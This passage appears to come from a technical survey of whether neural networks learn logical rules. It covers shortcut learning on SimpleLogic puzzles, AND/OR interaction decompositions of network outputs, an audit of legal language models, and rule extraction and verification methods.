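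After training, 35 of the 50 hidden cells each stayed near one extreme for two of the three conditions, whatever the direction of movement, and varied between positive and negative values for the third. One cell, for example, was steadily negative for "eye" and for "both", so a positive value meant the answer must be "hand", while a negative value left all three conditions possible. Belfiore and colleagues call these logical cells. When they added a second hidden layer, its cells settled at several distinct levels that corresponded to statements such as "eye or both". A single cell generally could not determine the answer, but the cells together could, and the conclusions drawn from them were always correct.

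In a harder task, networks had to classify coloured bars on a line as separate, partly overlapping or one inside the other. Networks with one, two and three hidden layers all reached an error of around 1%, but clear logical cells appeared only with three. The network with two hidden layers relied on something closer to Fourier analysis, which breaks a signal down into waves. Test accuracy could not have revealed this difference. The three-layer network also compared the lengths of the bars, although the labels did not cover length, and this helped it cope fairly well when the colours were swapped.

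Belfiore and colleagues acknowledge that a cell counts as logical only relative to the statements they tested, because there are too many possible statements to test them all. The pattern was also less clean with three bars, where cells behaved more like estimates of probability.

### An inference about a hidden ball

Psychologists test animals and preverbal children for simple logic by hiding a ball in one of two places, A or B, and then showing that A is empty. A subject who expects the ball in B has in effect reasoned "A or B, not A, therefore B". *Can Neural Networks Learn Implicit Logic from Physical Reasoning?* (2023) adapted this test for neural networks that learn from visual scenes.

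The networks learned to track objects hidden behind other objects, but they failed the test that required the inference, even after training directly on a task that had the same logic but looked different. In transfer-learning experiments, where a network trained on one task then learns another, the networks showed partial success by picking up on the structure that logically similar tasks share.

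Aaron Traylor's thesis *The Emergence of Symbolic Structure from Data in Prototype Neural Networks* (2024) includes a similar study and concludes that tracking models do not generalise to the inference unless their training data explicitly contain it. Traylor also tested small language models on propositional logic, and how well they distinguished between logical operators depended on how differently the data used them. Both results suggest that a network learns an operator only as far as its training examples require it.

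### SimpleLogic

The best-known negative result concerns a larger network, BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained it on SimpleLogic puzzles in very plain English. A puzzle might state that Alice is smart and cautious, that anyone smart and cautious is sad, and that anyone sad is quiet. The network must decide whether "Alice is quiet" follows. This statement follows in two steps. Any statement that does not follow counts as false. Each puzzle uses 5 to 30 adjectives, each rule has one to three conditions joined by AND, and reaching the answer takes at most six steps.

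A procedure called forward chaining solves every such puzzle. It applies each rule whose conditions are established, adds the conclusion to the facts, and repeats. Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT could carry out this procedure; they chose its weights by hand. The first layer sorts the text into facts and rules, and every later layer carries out one step. A 12-layer BERT with these weights solved all puzzles of up to ten steps, so a failure to learn the task cannot be due to lack of capacity.

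They then trained ordinary BERT models on puzzles and answers, generating the puzzles in two ways. The rules-first method draws random facts and rules, then works out the answer. The answers-first method decides which adjectives are true, then draws facts and rules that agree with those choices. Either method can produce any SimpleLogic puzzle, but some puzzles are more likely under one than the other. A third set, the modified answers-first puzzles, tends to have more alternative proofs.

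| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules-first | Answers-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers-first | Answers-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers-first | Rules-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
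| Both | Modified answers-first | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

Random guessing would get 50%. The correct procedure is the same for all the puzzles, so the accuracy of a network that had learned it would not depend on how the puzzles were generated. Training on both kinds of puzzle together did not help with the modified set.

Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to shortcuts, which they call statistical features. One is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more conclusions provable but never fewer, so puzzles with more rules tend to have more true answers. The answer was true for 49.9% of rules-first puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. Puzzles with longer rules tend to have fewer true answers, because longer rules have more conditions to meet. Combining features makes the answer easier to predict. Answering "true" every time is right for 90.8% of rules-first puzzles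 with 15 facts, and for 99.1% of those that also have 58 rules and an average rule length in a certain narrow range. These correlations vary with how the puzzles are generated, so a network that relies on them makes mistakes on puzzles generated differently.

To check that BERT was using the number of rules as a clue, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced rules-first set in which that number, up to 80, gave no clue to the answer. On six-step puzzles, the BERT trained on ordinary rules-first puzzles scored 88.3% on this set, down from 95.5%. A BERT trained on the balanced set scored 68.1% instead of 57.3% on answers-first puzzles, but most of the gap between the two kinds of puzzle remained.

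Removing all of them would require generating a very large number of puzzles. Balancing the number of rules up to 80 required generating ten times as many puzzles as Zhang and colleagues kept. Balancing just one combination of number of facts, rule length and number of rules would take at least 55 times as many. They conclude that nobody can remove every such feature from the data. This is convincing for puzzles drawn at random, but it leaves open whether a different way of training could make networks rely less on these features.

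### Later tests

In *Reasoning in Transformers*, Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) repeated the BERT experiment and found the same pattern. They also trained two versions of BART, a transformer of similar size that can write text. One learned to write out a whole proof before its answer. The other learned to name only the next rule to apply, while an ordinary program applied it, updated the facts and returned the new puzzle to the network.

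| System | Answers-first, tested on same | Answers-first, tested on rules-first | Rules-first, tested on same | Rules-first, tested on answers-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, answer only | 98.6% | 75.0% | 98.5% | 84.7% |
| BART, whole proof | 93.9% | 80.6% | 84.5% | 75.2% |
| BART, one step at a time, with program | 99.98% | 99.87% | 99.99% | 99.99% |

Writing out the proof did not fix the problem. The BART model trained to give the answer first and then the whole proof learned a new shortcut. It answered "false" too often on puzzles with many steps, because false answers were more common among those puzzles. The step-by-step system was almost perfect everywhere, but its training examples spelled out each step of forward chaining, so it had been trained to follow the rule. Most of its few errors involved rules that were not in the puzzle. In one case the network wrote "courageous" where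 the rule had "fearless", presumably because it had learned from earlier training on ordinary text that the words are similar.

Other datasets have produced similar failures. *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (2022) reports that RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, learned from specially constructed problems with two to six links and did just as well on problems with up to ten. But models trained on such problems did poorly on randomly generated ones, so success on longer problems does not guarantee success on problems from another source. Models can also learn a much cruder shortcut than the number of rules. In the original version of PARARULE Plus, another set of reasoning puzzles, the word "not" appeared in every question whose answer was "false" and in none whose answer was "true". *Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training* (2025) reports that transformers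 learned this pattern and easily reached perfect accuracy.

Balanced data do not always solve the problem. *Logic Satisfiability as a Probe for Inductive Biases in Neural Networks* (2025) describes networks trained to find values that make a formula true, using a dataset designed to eliminate superficial patterns. Transformers and two other kinds of network did well on formulas like those in training but had trouble with new combinations of operators, especially those involving NOT.

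The strongest counterexample is *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), in which small transformers had to follow a chain to its end. They could write down intermediate steps but were rewarded only for the final answer. They learned to follow the chain link by link, although much less efficient methods would also have earned the reward. They then solved every test example, including ones more complex than any in training. So a network can learn a general procedure from answers alone. But the result depends on the right training data, including enough simple examples, and following a chain requires no AND, OR or NOT.

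### Why the successes and failures are compatible

Adler and colleagues gave their networks one formula to learn. The input x3 was always paired with x11, so training could build that connection into the weights. In SimpleLogic, the rules are part of the input and change with every puzzle, so no fixed weight can represent a rule like "smart and cautious people are sad". The network has to learn a procedure that works for any set of rules.

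The training datasets also differed in which shortcuts they ruled out. In the experiments with four-variable clauses, Adler and colleagues made each false example by taking a clause and making only three of its four inputs true. They then added other true inputs, so that both true and false examples had four to six true inputs. This made counting the true inputs of little use, whereas counting the rules in SimpleLogic is very useful. This fits the theoretical finding that training tends toward low-degree functions.

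The contrast is also smaller than it looks, because the two groups of researchers tested different things. Adler and colleagues measured accuracy on inputs drawn in the same way as the training data, and BERT was also nearly perfect on that kind of test. Their analysis of the weights shows that the networks combined the right inputs, but not that the networks would stay accurate if, say, 12 of the 16 inputs were true. Overlapping codes are a specific reason to doubt that they would.

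Results from either group are hard to extend to large models. BERT had to answer SimpleLogic puzzles in a single pass, whereas current language models can write out intermediate steps, so its failure does not imply that they would fail. Finding codes in a single hidden layer also does not imply that large models contain them. When Adler and colleagues placed a layer in front of the network that mixed the inputs together, the weights looked random. The codes reappeared only when the researchers multiplied the weights by the mixing matrix, which they knew because they had chosen it. In a language model, every layer receives mixed signals from the layers before it, and researchers have no known formula to check against. Adler and colleagues propose recovering the codes one layer at a time, but do not yet have a method for identifying which features each layer passes on.

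## Describing a trained network's output as ANDs and ORs of its inputs

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University looks for logical structure in a trained network without reading its weights. It runs the network on many copies of one input, such as a photograph or a sentence, with different parts hidden, and writes the output as a sum of effects that depend on which parts are visible. This sum describes how the network as a whole responds and does not identify gates between internal components or rules over neurons.

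### From masked inputs to AND effects

The researcher divides the input into parts, usually about ten, such as regions of an image or phrases in a sentence. Each part is either left visible or masked, which means replaced with a neutral value such as the average colour, so n parts give 2ⁿ versions of the input, or 1,024 for ten parts. For each version the researcher records one number, v(T), where T is the set of visible parts. It is usually the log odds of an answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to that answer.

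An AND interaction is a numerical effect that appears only when every part in a set S is visible. Its size is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where |S| is the number of parts in S. The formula comes from game theory, where John Harsanyi introduced it in 1963 to measure interactions between players. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, applied it to neural networks.

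The phrase "green hand" can mean a beginner. Suppose a network's score for that meaning is 0 with both words masked, 1 with only one word visible, whichever it is, and 5 with both visible. Each word has an effect of 1 − 0 = 1. The pair has an effect of 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3 beyond the words' separate effects. Adding these effects to the fully masked score gives the network's output for the whole phrase, 0 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 5.

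Ren, Li and colleagues proved that this sum equals the network's output on every masked version of the input. But the formula turns 2ⁿ outputs into 2ⁿ effects, so the match is exact for any function, even a table of random numbers. An exact match is therefore not evidence that the network has learned anything logical. The method is informative only if a few effects are enough to reproduce the output, or if the same effects appear for other inputs and in other networks.

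### Fitting ANDs and ORs together

Some combinations look complicated when written with AND alone. In a film review containing the words "boring" and "disappointing", either word may be enough to signal a negative opinion. If the score is 0 with both masked and 2 otherwise, the AND effects are 2, 2 and −2, where the −2 corrects for counting the same thing twice. An OR interaction appears when at least one part in a set is visible, and a single OR effect of 2 describes the same four scores. The formula for OR effects is

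I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(N∖T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where N∖T means all parts except those in T.

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, use both AND and OR effects. They split each output v(T) into ½·v(T) + γ(T), which the AND effects must explain, and ½·v(T) − γ(T), which the OR effects must explain. They choose γ(T) to make the total absolute size of all effects as small as possible. This penalty, known as Lasso, tends to push many effects to zero. The fit becomes sparser still if each reconstructed output is allowed a small error, for example up to 5% of the difference between the outputs for the fully visible and fully masked inputs.

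Li and Zhang proved that the formula for AND effects gives the only set that reproduces every output from ANDs alone, and likewise for ORs. When ANDs and ORs are combined, more than one set of effects can reproduce the outputs. An input with ten parts has 2,048 possible effects for 1,024 outputs, and even choosing the set with the smallest total may leave more than one option. The scores for "green hand" fit AND effects of 1 for each word and 3 for the pair, with each word contributing separately. They fit equally well with an OR effect of 1, which either word triggers, and an AND effect of 4 for the pair. Both sets total 5, so the total doesn't favour either description.

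### How few effects are enough

The group's broadest test is by Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*. They applied the method to three kinds of network:

| Networks | Inputs | Parts per input |
|---|---|---|
| Four image classifiers (VGG-16 and three versions of ResNet) | 1,000 photographs | 10 blocks |
| Language models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1-distilled and Phi families, up to 14 billion parameters | 100 sentences | 10 words or phrases |
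| PointNet, which classifies three-dimensional shapes | 100 motorbikes | 9 named parts, such as the seat and front wheel |

They called an effect salient if it exceeded 2% of the average difference between the fully visible and fully masked outputs. The average number of salient effects per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1, depending on the network. Larger models did not have markedly more or fewer. The 100 largest effects, plus a constant, accounted for 99.7% of the variation in outputs across all masked versions (R² = 0.997).

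Random outputs could not be compressed in this way, so the result shows something about how trained networks respond to masking. It is less clear how much of this has to do with AND and OR. A network that only added up separate contributions from ten parts would need just ten effects, each involving a single part. The 0.997 would be more informative if it were compared with the figure for such a sum.

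A better test of the method uses networks whose target function is known. Ren, Li and colleagues trained five-layer networks to reproduce functions they had built from ANDs and ORs, then compared the strongest effects with the true terms. The average overlap, where 1 means the two sets of terms are identical, was 0.97 for an ordinary network and 0.98 for one with extra connections that skip layers. The method can therefore find such terms when a network's behaviour is a short sum of them.

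### Whether the same effects recur

If an effect reflects something the network learned, it should appear in more than one input. Zhang, Ren and Lou divided each of 50 photographs of people with glasses into nine facial parts and listed the 100 effects that were most often salient. The list covered 83.0% of the salient effects in an average photograph. A similar list for motorbikes covered 68.7%.

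A random list of 100 would cover only about 10%, since nine parts allow 1,022 AND and OR interactions. But that baseline is easy to beat, because a list of 100 can include all nine single parts and all 36 pairs in both AND and OR form. If most salient effects involve one or two parts, such a list will cover most of them whichever parts the network combines.

Zhang, Ren and Lou tested whether effects transfer between networks by comparing two pairs of language models on prompts for which both models in a pair predicted the same next token. They counted an effect as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign. Effects of single phrases and pairs of phrases were shared most often. In earlier experiments with smaller networks, reported in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) found that between 50% and 95% of one network's salient effects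 were also salient in another trained for the same task. The share was higher for stronger effects. For random sets of interactions of the same size, it was usually below 5%.

Zhang, Ren and Lou suggest that interactions may be more fundamental than individual neurons, which do not transfer in this way. But the effects depend only on a network's outputs, so two networks that respond similarly to masking will have similar effects even if they work differently inside. The effects also do not always match closely. When Ren, Li and colleagues trained pairs of identical five-layer networks from different random starts, the similarity of their effects was only 0.25 to 0.38 on three datasets, where 1 would mean identical effects. Adversarial training, which adds inputs altered to provoke mistakes, raised it to between 0.47 and 0.63.

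In one experiment, Li and Zhang gave some of the training examples random labels. The more random labels they used, the less often effects recurred across inputs, and the less consistently a given effect pushed towards the same category. Noisy inputs led to the same result. The formula matches the outputs of all these networks equally well, so recurrence depends on whether the training data contained a regularity to learn.

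### Why there are few effects

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, set out to prove that salient effects must be few. They assumed that no interaction involves more than a certain number of parts and that the average output does not fall as more parts become visible. They also limited how far masking can lower the average output. When masking reduces the number of visible parts from m to m′, the average must stay at least (m′/m)^p times its value with m parts visible, for some constant p.

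They checked the assumptions on 1,000 sentences with three language models. The average output rose steadily with the number of visible words for 85% to 90% of the sentences. Of 1,024 possible effects per sentence, about 29 to 51 were salient, while the upper bound from the proof averaged 184 to 293. Sentences that broke the assumption had more salient effects, 43 to 80 on average, still a small fraction of the total.

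Zhang, Ren and Lou need only two conditions. *Monotonicity* requires the average output to rise with the number of visible parts. *Smoothness* requires the gain from each additional part to change only gradually. If v̄(k) is the average output with k parts visible, then |v̄(k+2) − 2·v̄(k+1) + v̄(k)| must be at most C/n for some constant C. Neither condition involves the network's architecture, so the researchers expect similar patterns in other kinds of system.

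These conditions concern averages, in which large effects can cancel out. If half of all pairs have an effect of +1 and the other half −1, the pairs contribute nothing to the averages, however many there are. The proof accounts for this with a factor η between 0 and 1, which is small when effects cancel heavily. The bound on the number of salient effects is M/(η·ε), where ε is the threshold for salience and M is the smallest total strength compatible with the averages. Zhang, Ren and Lou measured η rather than deriving it, and found a mean of 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image classifiers. Measuring η requires computing all the effects, so the two conditions alone are not enough to predict that few effects will be salient.

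A bigger problem for the logical reading is that smooth behaviour can produce a short list of ANDs without any logic. Suppose a network's output is (k/10)², where k is the number of visible parts out of ten, regardless of what those parts contain. Each single part then has an effect of 0.01, each pair has an effect of 0.02, and all larger groups have an effect of zero. That makes 55 effects, about as many as Ren, Gao and colleagues counted in language models, and all 55 would pass their threshold of 5% of the largest effect. The function also meets all the conditions in both proofs. But the 45 pair effects are hardly 45 rules about pairs, since the score depends only on how many parts are visible.

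A precise logical rule can also produce many large effects. Parity, which is hard to learn by gradient descent, is one example. If a network outputs +1 when an odd number of parts are visible and −1 otherwise, every set of k parts has an AND effect of size 2ᵏ, up to 1,024 for all ten. Ren, Gao and colleagues list parity among the cases where effects are not sparse, together with periodic functions, random noise and, when only ANDs are available, large ORs. A short list of effects therefore shows that a few ANDs and ORs describe the output well, but not that the network follows a logical rule.

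### Simple and complex interactions

The *order* of an interaction is the number of parts it involves. To find out which orders generalise, Zhang, Ren and Lou split a set of training photographs in two and trained one VGG-16 network on each half. They counted an effect as generalisable if both networks had it. Measured by strength, more than 70% of single-part effects were generalisable, compared with about 33% of six-part effects. Across all orders, 42.7% of the positive effects and 31.6% of the negative ones were generalisable, so most of the total strength was specific to one network.

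Part of the difference between simple and complex interactions may come from the formula. An effect of order k adds and subtracts 2ᵏ outputs, so small errors in those outputs accumulate. If two networks' outputs differ by independent random amounts, their effects will typically differ by about 1.4 times as much as the outputs do for single parts, and 8 times as much for sets of six. Complex effects would therefore look less transferable even if the networks differed only by noise. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) notes that a little noise in the output can significantly change the extracted interactions, especially those of high order, and describes a procedure for removing it.

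*Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) first reported that the order of interactions also changes during training. Before training, a network with random weights has mainly medium-order interactions. In the first phase, these shrink and simple interactions come to dominate. In the second phase, increasingly complex interactions appear. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, found the same sequence in networks for images, text and three-dimensional shapes. The second phase began at about the time test error started to diverge from training error, the usual sign of overfitting. In the 2026 experiments, a network trained for 256 passes through its data had mostly single-part and two-part interactions after eight passes.

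Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* that the interactions added in the second phase were mostly of medium order, with few very simple or very complex ones, much like those in an untrained network. Random noise would give a similar distribution. Ten parts can form 210 sets of six but only ten sets of one, and noise makes each six-part effect larger than a single-part effect, so the total strength peaks at order six.

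Untrained networks are therefore a partial control, showing that simple interactions come from training and are not produced automatically by the formula. This agrees with the preference for low-degree functions that Abbe and colleagues found, since the highest order in an AND-only description is the function's degree. But the curves for different stages of training show only relative strengths, so we cannot tell from them whether an untrained network would need many more effects than a trained one to match its outputs. Counting the salient effects in the same network before and after training would answer this question.

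Simple interactions that generalise may still be the wrong ones. The two halves of the photograph collection came from the same source, so any shortcut present in both would pass the test. For example, Li and Zhang coloured all the birds in one dataset blue and all the background regions red. Networks trained on these images made less use of interactions between several parts, because colour alone gave the answer. When a network relies on such a shortcut, its simple effects recur in every image and every similarly trained network, but they become useless once the colours change.

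### What masking leaves out

The number and size of the effects depend on the mask values as well as on the network. Suppose a network multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If masking sets an input to 0, the only effect is an AND of size 1. If masking sets it to 0.5, each input has an effect of 0.25, their AND has an effect of 0.25, and the network still outputs 0.25 when both are masked. Ren, Li and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity depends on the mask values, and they adjusted those values within a small range around the average to make the effects sparser. As they point out, the effects match the network's outputs exactly whatever mask values are chosen, so the match can't be used to decide which values are right.

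The interactions also depend on which parts of the input are chosen. For the photographs, Zhang, Ren and Lou divided an early layer's output into 25 blocks and masked only the ten with the highest average activation. The other 15 stayed visible throughout, so the effects describe how the ten blocks act when the rest are present. Analysing all 25 would require 2²⁵ runs, or about 34 million, per photograph. For text, the researchers picked meaningful phrases by hand, and a different division would yield different interactions. Many of the masked versions, such as a sentence with eight of its ten phrases blanked out, are also unlike anything in the network's training data.

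There is no NOT interaction, but negative effects can express some negations. The rule "fever AND stiff neck AND NOT recent vaccination" becomes an AND effect of +1 for the two symptoms and an AND effect of −1 for all three conditions. ORs also involve negation. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) shows that when AND effects and OR effects each explain half the output, treating the masked parts of the input as visible and the visible parts as masked turns an OR effect into an AND effect with the opposite sign. This is De Morgan's law again, since "at least one part is visible" means "not all parts are masked".

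In all these cases, however, NOT means that part of the input is masked, not that a statement is false. For example, masking the phrase "no recent vaccination" in a patient's record removes that information, but doesn't change the record to state that the patient was recently vaccinated. A large AND effect between this phrase and two symptoms shows that the network responds to the phrase, but doesn't show that it would respond in the opposite way to "recent vaccination".

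The hospital alarm shows how an exact description can miss a fault. The correct neuron was ReLU(f + s − v − 1), and the faulty one, ReLU(f + s − 1), left out vaccination. Suppose masking sets a condition to 0. For an unvaccinated patient with both symptoms, each neuron has exactly one effect, an AND of size 1 between fever and stiff neck. For every other patient in the winter's records, neither neuron has any effect. The neurons' outputs differ only for vaccinated patients with both symptoms, and masking cannot create such a patient from any of those records, because it only turns a 1 into a 0. The description of the faulty neuron is exact, as short as possible, and the same for every patient who sets off the alarm, but nothing in it indicates that the neuron would raise false alarms in spring.

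A different masking value would have revealed the difference. If masking replaced vaccination with 0.3, perhaps the proportion of vaccinated patients, the correct neuron would output 1 for the unvaccinated patient with both symptoms when vaccination was visible and 0.7 when it was masked. The faulty neuron would output 1 both times. But a researcher would have to know that vaccination mattered to choose that value on purpose. A match on 1,024 masked versions of one input does not establish that a rule is reliable on other inputs.

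### The group's answers to the objections

In 2023, Li and Zhang raised the main objection to their own group's work: an interaction might be "just a mathematical transformation" that guarantees the sum comes out right. They therefore tested for properties that the mathematics does not guarantee: few salient effects, recurrence across inputs and across networks, and a consistent push towards one category. Most of the networks they examined had these properties. They described this as experimental evidence, not proof, that networks learn symbolic concepts.

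Ren, Zhang and colleagues observe that a simpler model's ability to reproduce a network's outputs does not fully guarantee that the two use the same patterns of inference. They nevertheless draw a stronger conclusion about their own interactions, calling them faithful because they match the network's outputs on every masked input, are few, and recur. These properties are stronger evidence than a match on ordinary inputs, but they still concern outputs, so two different internal computations that give the same outputs under masking would receive the same description.

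Researchers outside the group have criticised explanations of this kind, which are fitted to a network after training. Cynthia Rudin warned that inaccurate explanations could do harm where the stakes are high. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues described failures in healthcare and called relying on such methods for medical decisions a false hope. Ren, Zhang and colleagues cite both criticisms, which concern explanation methods in general, and present their theorems as a response. The theorems address the complaint that an explanation may not match the network's outputs, but they cannot make the choice of parts and masks medically meaningful.

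By 2026 the claim had become more modest. Zhang, Ren and Lou write that ANDs and ORs are not the only way to represent what a network does, and that their method projects the network's patterns of inference "onto the space of interactions". They accept that the result is not fully equivalent to the network's true function, and recommend it as a concise way of looking at the network. The experiments support this weaker claim, but the paper's title refers to the emergence of symbolic patterns in the networks themselves.

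### An audit of legal language models

*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* uses the method to test whether language models that reach the right legal judgment do so for acceptable reasons. It covers two general models, from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, and two trained on legal texts, SaulLM (English) and BAI-Law (Chinese). The researchers chose 100 cases at random from each of several sets. Two senior lawyers picked ten informative phrases from each case, and 16 legal experts and volunteers labelled each phrase by majority vote as relevant to the judgment, irrelevant, or forbidden (for example, because it described something another person had done).

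The researchers then classified the interactions by a fixed rule. An AND interaction counted as reliable if it contained at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden one. They divided each OR effect equally among its phrases and counted only the relevant phrases' shares as reliable. "Reliable" in this audit means acceptable by these labels, which does not establish whether the model follows a rule on every input. Overall, more than half of the interactions failed the test. In individual cases, the reliable share of the total strength ranged from about 32% to 87%.

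In one case, Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, causing a slight injury. Bob then hit Charlie with a shovel and killed him. SaulLM correctly judged that Andy had committed assault. "Slightly injured" and "bit" raised the score for that judgment by 0.47 and 0.33. But "with a shovel", which describes Bob's weapon, raised it by 0.93, and "death" lowered it by 1.04. Only 41.5% of the total strength counted as reliable for SaulLM, and 44.5% for BAI-Law, which also judged the case correctly.

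The shovel is a convincing example of a correct answer reached for a bad reason, since Bob's weapon should not count as evidence against Andy. The overall percentage is harder to interpret because the experts labelled phrases, not interactions, and the rule can be too generous or too strict. It accepts an AND of "bit" and "morning", although the time of day is irrelevant. It also rejects every AND that includes "death", although a careful reader must consider the death to work out which of the two men caused it. A different mask or choice of phrases could also change the figures.

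The audit also reports that positive and negative effects cancelled out by more than 60% in nearly every combination of model and dataset, and treats this as a sign of ambiguity. But effects can also cancel in an exact rule. For a vaccinated patient with both symptoms, the correct hospital rule consists of one effect of +1 and one of −1, which cancel completely. The audit also suggests that its finding that most interactions were simple applies to long chains of reasoning, but we can't learn much about those from it, because the researchers measured the score of the judgment itself, not any reasoning the model might have written out beforehand.

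The audit's clearest evidence of a fault does not depend on the decomposition. In another case, two men with a knife robbed Andy, described as a judge, and SaulLM answered "Robbery". When the researchers changed Andy's occupation to volunteer or programmer, the model answered "Not mentioned". With lawyer or policeman, it answered "Robbery" again. The victim's occupation has no bearing on whether the two men committed robbery. The researchers suspected the phrase giving his occupation because of the interactions, and changing it in an otherwise normal text confirmed that it affected the verdict.

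## Extracting rules from hidden activations and proving them

Masking shows how a network responds to variants of one input. An older line of research aims to replace the whole network with rules that people can read. Some recent tools are also designed to prove that such rules hold for every input in a region.

### Early methods

In 1993, Towell and Shavlik proposed an influential format for rules, "if at least M of these N conditions are true, then Q", as recounted in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The format suits neurons well. For example, ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 1) is above zero exactly when at least two of three true-or-false inputs are true. AND is the case M = N, and OR is the case M = 1. The format is also compact, since writing a 5-of-10 rule with only AND and OR would mean listing 252 combinations. To find such rules, Towell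 and Shavlik grouped similar weights, replaced the weights in each group with their average, removed unimportant groups and retrained the network. The rules therefore described a simplified network rather than the original.

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presents TREPAN, an algorithm that uses a trained network to label inputs and fits a decision tree to those labels, without using the network's weights. A decision tree is a branching series of questions. Each path through it is an AND of conditions, and the paths that end in the same answer form an OR. Security researchers still extract trees this way from classifiers of network traffic.

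Both methods approximate the network, but Snyder and Vishwanath (2019) showed in *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits* how to rewrite a yes-or-no ReLU network exactly, as ANDs and ORs of linear conditions. Their method relies on ReLU being a maximum. A maximum is at least zero if any of its terms is, which makes it an OR, while a minimum is at least zero only if all its terms are, which makes it an AND. For the XOR network described earlier, if an output of at least 0.5 counts as "yes" and s is x1 + x2, the method produces four linear conditions that simplify to "s ≥ 0.5 AND s ≤ 1.5". This rule matches the network's answer for every pair of real numbers, not only for zeros and ones.

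With one hidden layer of n neurons, the formula starts with 2ⁿ conditions, so people can read it only if most of the conditions are eliminated. In one experiment with two-dimensional data, a network with about 700,000 parameters reduced to an OR of six linear conditions. Snyder and Vishwanath also trained networks to separate images of the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The resulting circuits nearly always contained conditions that picked out individual digits, although the training labels showed only which of the two groups each image belonged to.

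A description of a network's rule can be exact even when the rule is bad. One of these networks scored 100% on its training images and 78% on test images. The part of its circuit for excluding fours had memorised the training examples, and the network accepted 45% of the fours in the test set. Snyder and Vishwanath replaced that part with a separately trained network, which reduced the share of fours accepted to 9% and raised test accuracy to 83%.

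### Why high fidelity is not a guarantee

Rules extracted from larger networks are usually approximate, so researchers report their fidelity, meaning how closely they reproduce the network's own outputs. High fidelity does not show that the rules are correct, because the network may be wrong, or that they capture what the network does well. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear models to the outputs of networks that predict numbers. Some of these models had high fidelity but predicted the real data worse than linear models trained on the data directly. They reproduced most of the networks' output but missed the part that made the networks better than a simple model.

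Fidelity also depends on which inputs the researcher samples. On the winter's hospital records, the rule "fever AND stiff neck" has 100% fidelity to both the faulty alarm neuron and the correct one. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, notes that researchers often use "fidelity" to mean agreement with the training data, which makes the figure even less informative about other inputs.

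High average agreement between a simple model and a network can hide disagreement near the network's decision boundary. *AtomEx* (2026) describes simple scorecards that imitate an image classifier with 99% fidelity, measured mostly on images unrelated to the scorecard's category. When the classifier came close to accepting an image, the scorecards for two categories agreed with it only 51% and 80% of the time, although these figures rest on 13 and 5 images. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern for simple models fitted near a network's decision boundary. Disagreement in the region closest to the boundary, which contained only 4.3% of the evaluation samples, was about twice the average.

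A stricter standard tests the rules by intervening on the network. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) accepts a rule as faithful to a network only if it matches the network's probabilities, accuracy and choices on unseen data, and still passes after the researchers disable parts of the network that the rule does not include. This excludes rules that only happen to match the output. By contrast, the method in *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* (2026) converts each layer of an attention network into truth tables and if-then rules, but fits them to activations observed on the training data. This fit alone does not guarantee that the rules hold for activations that did not occur on that data.

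### Prophecy

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that looks for rules in one layer of a network and then tries to prove them. The tool runs the network on many inputs and records either that layer's activations or only whether each neuron is on (above zero) or off. It then trains a decision tree to predict the network's output from these records. Each path through the tree that leads to a single answer becomes a rule, such as "if neuron 2 is on AND neuron 0 is off, the output is label 1".

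In the worked example, a network recognises handwritten digits. Its last two layers have 32 and 10 neurons. The rules below were correct for every training image they covered.

| Predicted result | Layer | Condition | Support | Precision, unseen images | Recall, unseen images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled 2 | 32 neurons | 15 on/off states | 917 | 94.7% | 18.4% |
| Correctly labelled 5 | 10 neurons | 12 thresholds | 4,332 | 100% | 78.2% |
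| Wrongly labelled | 32 neurons | 7 thresholds | 54 | 80% | 30% |

*Support* is the number of training images that satisfy a rule's condition. *Precision* is how often the predicted result occurs when the condition holds, and *recall* is the share of all cases with that result that the rule covers. The rule for 2 covers less than a fifth of the correctly labelled twos, so the network must recognise the rest through other patterns. The rule held for all 917 training images it covered, but failed for about one in 19 of those it covered among unseen images.

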